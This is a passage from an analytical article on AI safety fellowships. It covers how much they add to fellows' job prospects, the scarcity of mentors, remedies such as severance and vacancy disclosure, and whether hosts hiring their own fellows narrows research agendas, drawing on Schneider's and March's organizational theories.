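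That 57% suggests that placement rates can overstate a fellowship's effect, because many people who come close to winning one are determined and capable enough to enter the field without it. If 60% of GovAI's fellows have AI governance jobs after a year, but 40% of its rejected finalists do too (an invented number), the fellowship added 20 percentage points. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers and knows who its finalists were, so it could look up the finalists' careers in the same way.

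The effect is probably not the same size for AI fellowships. Public-sector fellows spend one or two years in a government job, and some agencies can hire them directly at the end. Most AI fellows have a few months, often with a host that has no vacancy. Government is also an enormous employer that hires slowly (the federal government takes 98 days on average), so a shortcut helps a lot. Some of the mechanisms may still be similar. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Linos suggested that fellowships work because people apply once instead of dozens of times, have a cohort to support them and gain prestige. She thought the main barrier was access to government jobs, not a lack of motivation. Many career changers make the same complaint about jobs in AI safety.

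### More fellows than mentors

The average fellow's odds of getting a job are likely to get worse. Technical AI safety fellowships would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, according to a rough estimate from that spring, and governance programs would add several hundred. Many technical programs admit fewer than 3% of applicants, so most of these people have already been through a very selective process. Some programs still leave places empty because they can't find enough applicants they want to admit.

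The shortage is mainly one of supervisors. In the MATS interviews, employers said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Money for salaries does not solve this. The employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision, and several complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only with close support. Many also expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. The interviews were mostly about technical research, so they are weaker evidence for governance.

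A fellow can do good work and still get no offer because nobody has time to manage another junior colleague. Employers who know how scarce mentors are should not hold the missing offer against the fellow, but they may anyway, especially if the host was hiring at the time.

Some people give up. Seven of the career changers interviewed for *New talent is coming* had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable. Most interviewees had come forward after an earlier article about problems in the field's hiring, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people. But it includes people who never got a fellowship, whom alumni statistics leave out.

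### Possible remedies

Open Philanthropy's promise of three months' severance pay directly addressed the loss of income after a trial, but it would be expensive to copy. If IAPS took 45 people at $18,000 each, the stipends would come to $810,000, and three months' severance for everyone not hired would nearly double that. On a fixed budget, IAPS could then take only about half as many fellows. One month's severance would cut the number from 45 to about 34. IAPS already offers smaller forms of support, giving some fellows extra money for a career transition and letting many extend their stay. An extension may be better for fellows than severance because they can apply for jobs while still attached to a known organization, but the host has to approve it.

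A host could easily help applicants judge their odds of being hired by announcing, before anyone resigns from a job, how many research vacancies it expects in the next year and how it treats former fellows who apply. A host that will probably have no vacancies would lose some good applicants by saying so, but those are the people who would have been most disappointed later. Clear criteria for a job offer would also help, though they would make the fellowship feel more like an audition.

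Conversion rates like those Anthropic publishes are useful but easy to misread. In a cohort of twelve, one extra hire moves the rate by about eight percentage points. A low rate may mean that the host made few offers, or that most of the fellows wanted to work in government. A host judged on its rate might also start rejecting applicants who plan to go elsewhere. Hosts would give a clearer picture by publishing how many fellows wanted a job with them, how many got an offer and how many accepted.

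Open hiring alongside the fellowship mainly helps people who could not take a fellowship, and it means more competition for the fellows. GovAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk have both done this, but IAPS ran its frontier security search as a closed round, asking readers to pass the advertisement to strong candidates instead of posting it. Former fellows are likely to hear about such a round, but a parent who could not spend two weeks in Washington may not.

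One proposal from the MATS interviews is aimed more directly at fellows who leave without an offer. Every mentor would fill in a standard evaluation of the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, which the fellow could take to other employers. Some employers also wanted four-week trials, so that they could assess four or five times as many people. These would take less of each fellow's time but leave them with less finished work to show anyone else. For rejected applicants, the 2026 post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that suggest other ways to develop their skills.

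Of these measures, disclosing vacancies is the obvious one to start with, because it takes no money away from fellowship places. Standard evaluations could do more for a good fellow whose host cannot hire, but in such a small field, a lukewarm evaluation could hurt someone's chances with one employer after another. Fellows should therefore be able to read their evaluations and decide who else sees them.

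## Whether hiring from fellows narrows research

A host that hires its own fellows may gradually study fewer subjects. Mentors tend to admit people whose projects they feel able to judge, which usually means projects close to their own. Fellows who want a job have a reason to choose topics near the host's main agenda, where staff are more likely to notice their work and to have a vacancy. Some of the fellows who are hired become mentors and select new fellows in the same way.

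Because fellowships are short, fellows may feel more pressure to choose low-risk projects. A fellow who extends a staff member's work can often finish a paper in three months, while one who tries an unfamiliar question may have nothing finished to show the people who decide on job offers.

### Schneider and March

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organizations grow more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places where they expect to fit in, employers choose applicants who resemble the current staff, and those who fit badly leave. *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) summarizes the theory as predicting that this sameness makes an organization less able to respond to change, so that it eventually stagnates. In a fellowship, all three steps can happen before anyone has a permanent job. The host selects the fellows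 and then selects among them for permanent jobs, and a fellow who fits badly leaves when the contract ends.

Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Bretz and colleagues had students choose between job offers from two imaginary employers, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded cooperation. They measured 14 personality needs and expected the two groups of students to differ in their need for achievement and need for company, but only the need for achievement differed. Another test, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, found no link between personality similarity and who left.

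The best evidence for Schneider's view is *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), which studied about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that those in the same organization had relatively similar personalities. But comparing organizations cannot show that any of them became more uniform over time, and people with similar personalities can work on very different research questions.

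The organization theorist James March offers a reason to worry about sameness of belief in particular. His 1991 paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of what an organization already does well. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so organizations tend to do too much of it.

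March simulated an organization with 50 people, who held beliefs about 30 features of the world, and a "code" of official beliefs. In each round, people adopted some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifted toward the views of people whose beliefs were more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone held the same beliefs, including some false ones. These shared beliefs were most accurate when the code changed quickly and people were slow to adopt it.

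Newcomers helped when staff adopted the code quickly. They knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was new to the organization. They mattered even more when the world kept changing. Without turnover, the code's accuracy eventually fell to chance, but replacing about 10% of people each round kept it at a moderate level. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which added more features of real organizations to the simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helped.

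The newcomers in March's model had random beliefs, though, and he warned that recruits whose beliefs already resembled the organization's would contribute much less. A former fellow who met a mentor every week for months probably has such beliefs. But an organization can also learn from fellows it never hires. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025, while its research team grew only from 11 to 17, so its staff met far more new people through fellowships than they could have through hiring alone.

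### How far the drift could go

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the narrowing could build up. Suppose half of a cohort of 100 fellows works on the host's main agenda, and each of them has a 15% chance of getting a job there, compared with 10% for the others. On average, the host would hire 7.5 fellows from the main-agenda half and 5 from the other half, so 60% of its hires would have worked on the main agenda.

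If the next cohort mirrors those hires, 60% of its fellows will work on the main agenda. The same advantage would then raise that share to 69% among the cohort's hires, and to 77% after one more round.

| Share of hires from the main agenda | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cohort mirrors the previous hires | 60% | 69% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| Half the places mirror them, half stay evenly split | 60% | 65% | 67% | 69% |
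| Every cohort stays evenly split | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The drift depends on each cohort mirroring the previous hires. If a host admits an evenly split cohort each time, it still favors its main agenda, but the imbalance does not grow. Splitting just half the places evenly is enough to keep the main agenda's share below 70%.

Existing staff also slow the drift, because new hires are seldom the only mentors. Suppose an organization has 20 researchers, split evenly between the main agenda and other work. It hires four fellows a year, nobody leaves, and each cohort mirrors the whole staff. After three years, the main agenda's share of the staff has risen only from 50% to 54%.

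The fellowship is also responsible only for bias beyond that of ordinary hiring. If an open hiring round favored main-agenda candidates by a factor of 1.3, their share of hires would reach 69% by the third round without any fellowship. The fellowship would then account for about 8 percentage points of the 27-point rise.

### What hosts invite fellows to study

No published study appears to have measured the range of topics at a research organization before and after it began hiring its fellows. The available evidence consists mostly of the topics hosts invite fellows to study and the hosts' descriptions of their own research.

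The Center on Long-Term Risk, which has hired most of its recent researchers from its fellows, comes closest to fitting the narrowing argument. Its 2026 call for fellows centered on model personas, the characters that language models take on. The center wants to know when these personas develop traits such as spite or sadism that could motivate an AI to cause suffering. It also wanted fellows to study safe Pareto improvements, changes to how AIs bargain that make conflict less harmful without altering anyone's bargaining position. It expected to take at most one fellow, preferably someone who already knew its work, for macrostrategy, the study of which interventions in AI development robustly reduce the risk of extreme suffering.

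But the center's leaders had chosen this direction before the 2026 call for fellows. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. The next month, Taylor and Cook (2025) announced in *2025 Plans* that most of the center's research would be empirical work with language models, partly to build a reputation in one area. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) reported that the research team had made substantial progress on the personas agenda and that the leadership was discussing future priorities with the board. The trial therefore probably did not cause the change, although it may make the change last by supplying staff who specialize in personas.

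The limit of one macrostrategy fellow may also be less strict than it sounds. The center deliberately took only four fellows in 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), and one person would be a quarter of another cohort that size. Applicants for empirical work could also propose their own projects. And the center later hired Niels Warncke, a newcomer to the subject who hardly shared its code when he arrived.

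GovAI gives its fellows much more freedom to choose their topics, and some of them have outside supervisors. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* announcement asked for a broad range of political perspectives and listed disciplines from computer science to history and sociology. Its "team fit" criterion covers openness to feedback, honesty and a serious interest in helping the world handle advanced AI, but does not mention any particular research agenda. Interviewers' own views could still influence how they judge an applicant's ability to prioritize, since researchers may disagree about which questions are urgent. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) reports that some fellows worked on subjects entirely new to them, while others extended earlier work.

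By its own account, GovAI's staff research also covered a wider range of topics in 2025 than in earlier years, from AI's economic effects to the governance of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. For 2026 it planned to add military and other state uses of AI, the automation of AI research, and society's resilience to harm from AI. GovAI gave no count of topics, and a larger team would cover more subjects anyway.

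A bigger problem with using GovAI as a counterexample is that its researchers seem to come mostly from the Scholar year and rarely from the three-month fellowship. Two of the Scholars it kept on, Matthew van der Merwe and John Halstead, had presented together on which threats companies' safety frameworks should cover, a topic close to the work of the threat modeling team that Halstead took over. GovAI may have favored people who fit its agenda, or it may have needed staff for a subject it had only recently taken up.

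Astra spreads its fellows across many employers. In 2026 Constellation advertised a strategy and governance stream with more than 25 mentors, from organizations including IAPS, RAND, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Experienced applicants could also take an "independent" route, working without a mentor on neglected problems such as concentration of power. This route removes the first step of the narrowing argument, though Constellation still chooses who gets a place. Constellation also wanted everyone in the stream to have engaged with AI safety before, so fellows with a wide choice of mentors may still come from one fairly small community.

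### A closed culture

Some critics think research narrows across the whole field, long before a host makes a job offer. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Many members came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The researchers examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. If they are right, many applicants have absorbed the field's assumptions before they meet a mentor.

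In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that the prevailing technical agenda cannot answer critical questions about AI, and that limiting AI's dangers takes a sociotechnical approach, which also studies the people and institutions around the technology. A host with only technical mentors would struggle to judge a sociotechnical project, and could reject it without being hostile to the subject.

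Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by examining its internal workings, as an example of research clustering in one area. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the area's popularity on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, have joked that academics joined in because students needed advisors and funders needed people to fund. The clustering could have happened even if every organization had hired only through open competition. It can also reverse quickly when leaders change their minds, as when Google DeepMind pulled back from some of this work.

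There is some evidence that people in the field disagree more than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to these views than expected. The interviews are weaker evidence that research in the field is varied, because people who disagree about the biggest dangers may still work on similar projects.

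### Deference and shared agendas

In a 2023 post about the risks of growing the field too fast, MATS responded to the concern that newcomers defer to their mentors and stop questioning the assumptions behind the work. It advises participants to "download but don't defer", which means learning how a mentor thinks without assuming the mentor is right. One month into the in-person program, each participant has to write a plan that identifies a threat and explains how the project would reduce it. Seminars include opposing views, and MATS tries to house people from different research streams together. Several participants changed mentors when their interests diverged.

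These precautions seem sensible, but MATS did not report whether participants' views became more or less like their mentors'. Changing mentors is also riskier for a fellow who wants an open job on their current mentor's team. And the precautions begin after admission, so they don't address recruitment. At the time, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in AI safety forums and chat groups.

Mentoring works better when the mentor and fellow share interests. A mentor who knows the subject can tell a fellow in the second week that somebody has already tried the idea, which could save a month of a three-month project. Variety also has drawbacks for a team. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes research linking workplace diversity to more conflict and turnover, but also to more innovation and better strategic decisions. A small host may therefore do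 better to focus on a few subjects, provided that other hosts focus on different ones.

Ordinary hiring has similar biases. Open Philanthropy found most of its strongest candidates in 2018 through its existing networks. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that vetting applicants for a new team was far easier when Altair already knew them. A fellowship can at least turn a stranger into someone the employer knows, so ending fellowships might make hiring more insular.

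### Researchers and everyone else

Narrowing can also affect which kinds of work the field does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the field's training programs as strongly oriented toward research, and critics argue that this also affects hiring for other jobs. Someone who has completed a selective research fellowship looks committed to the field and has colleagues who can vouch for them. An experienced manager or campaigner from outside the field has neither advantage, and may lose a management or advocacy job to a researcher whose main talent is something else.

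The usual reply is that a technical organization can teach a good researcher to manage people more easily than it can teach a manager enough of the science to set priorities. This is reasonable for research team leaders, but much less so for fundraisers or event organizers. Part of the problem may also be that employers can recognize excellent work in a research fellowship but may not recognize its equivalent in an unfamiliar career. GovAI's Applied Track could help because its fellows complete a project outside traditional research, which gives employers an example of such work to judge.
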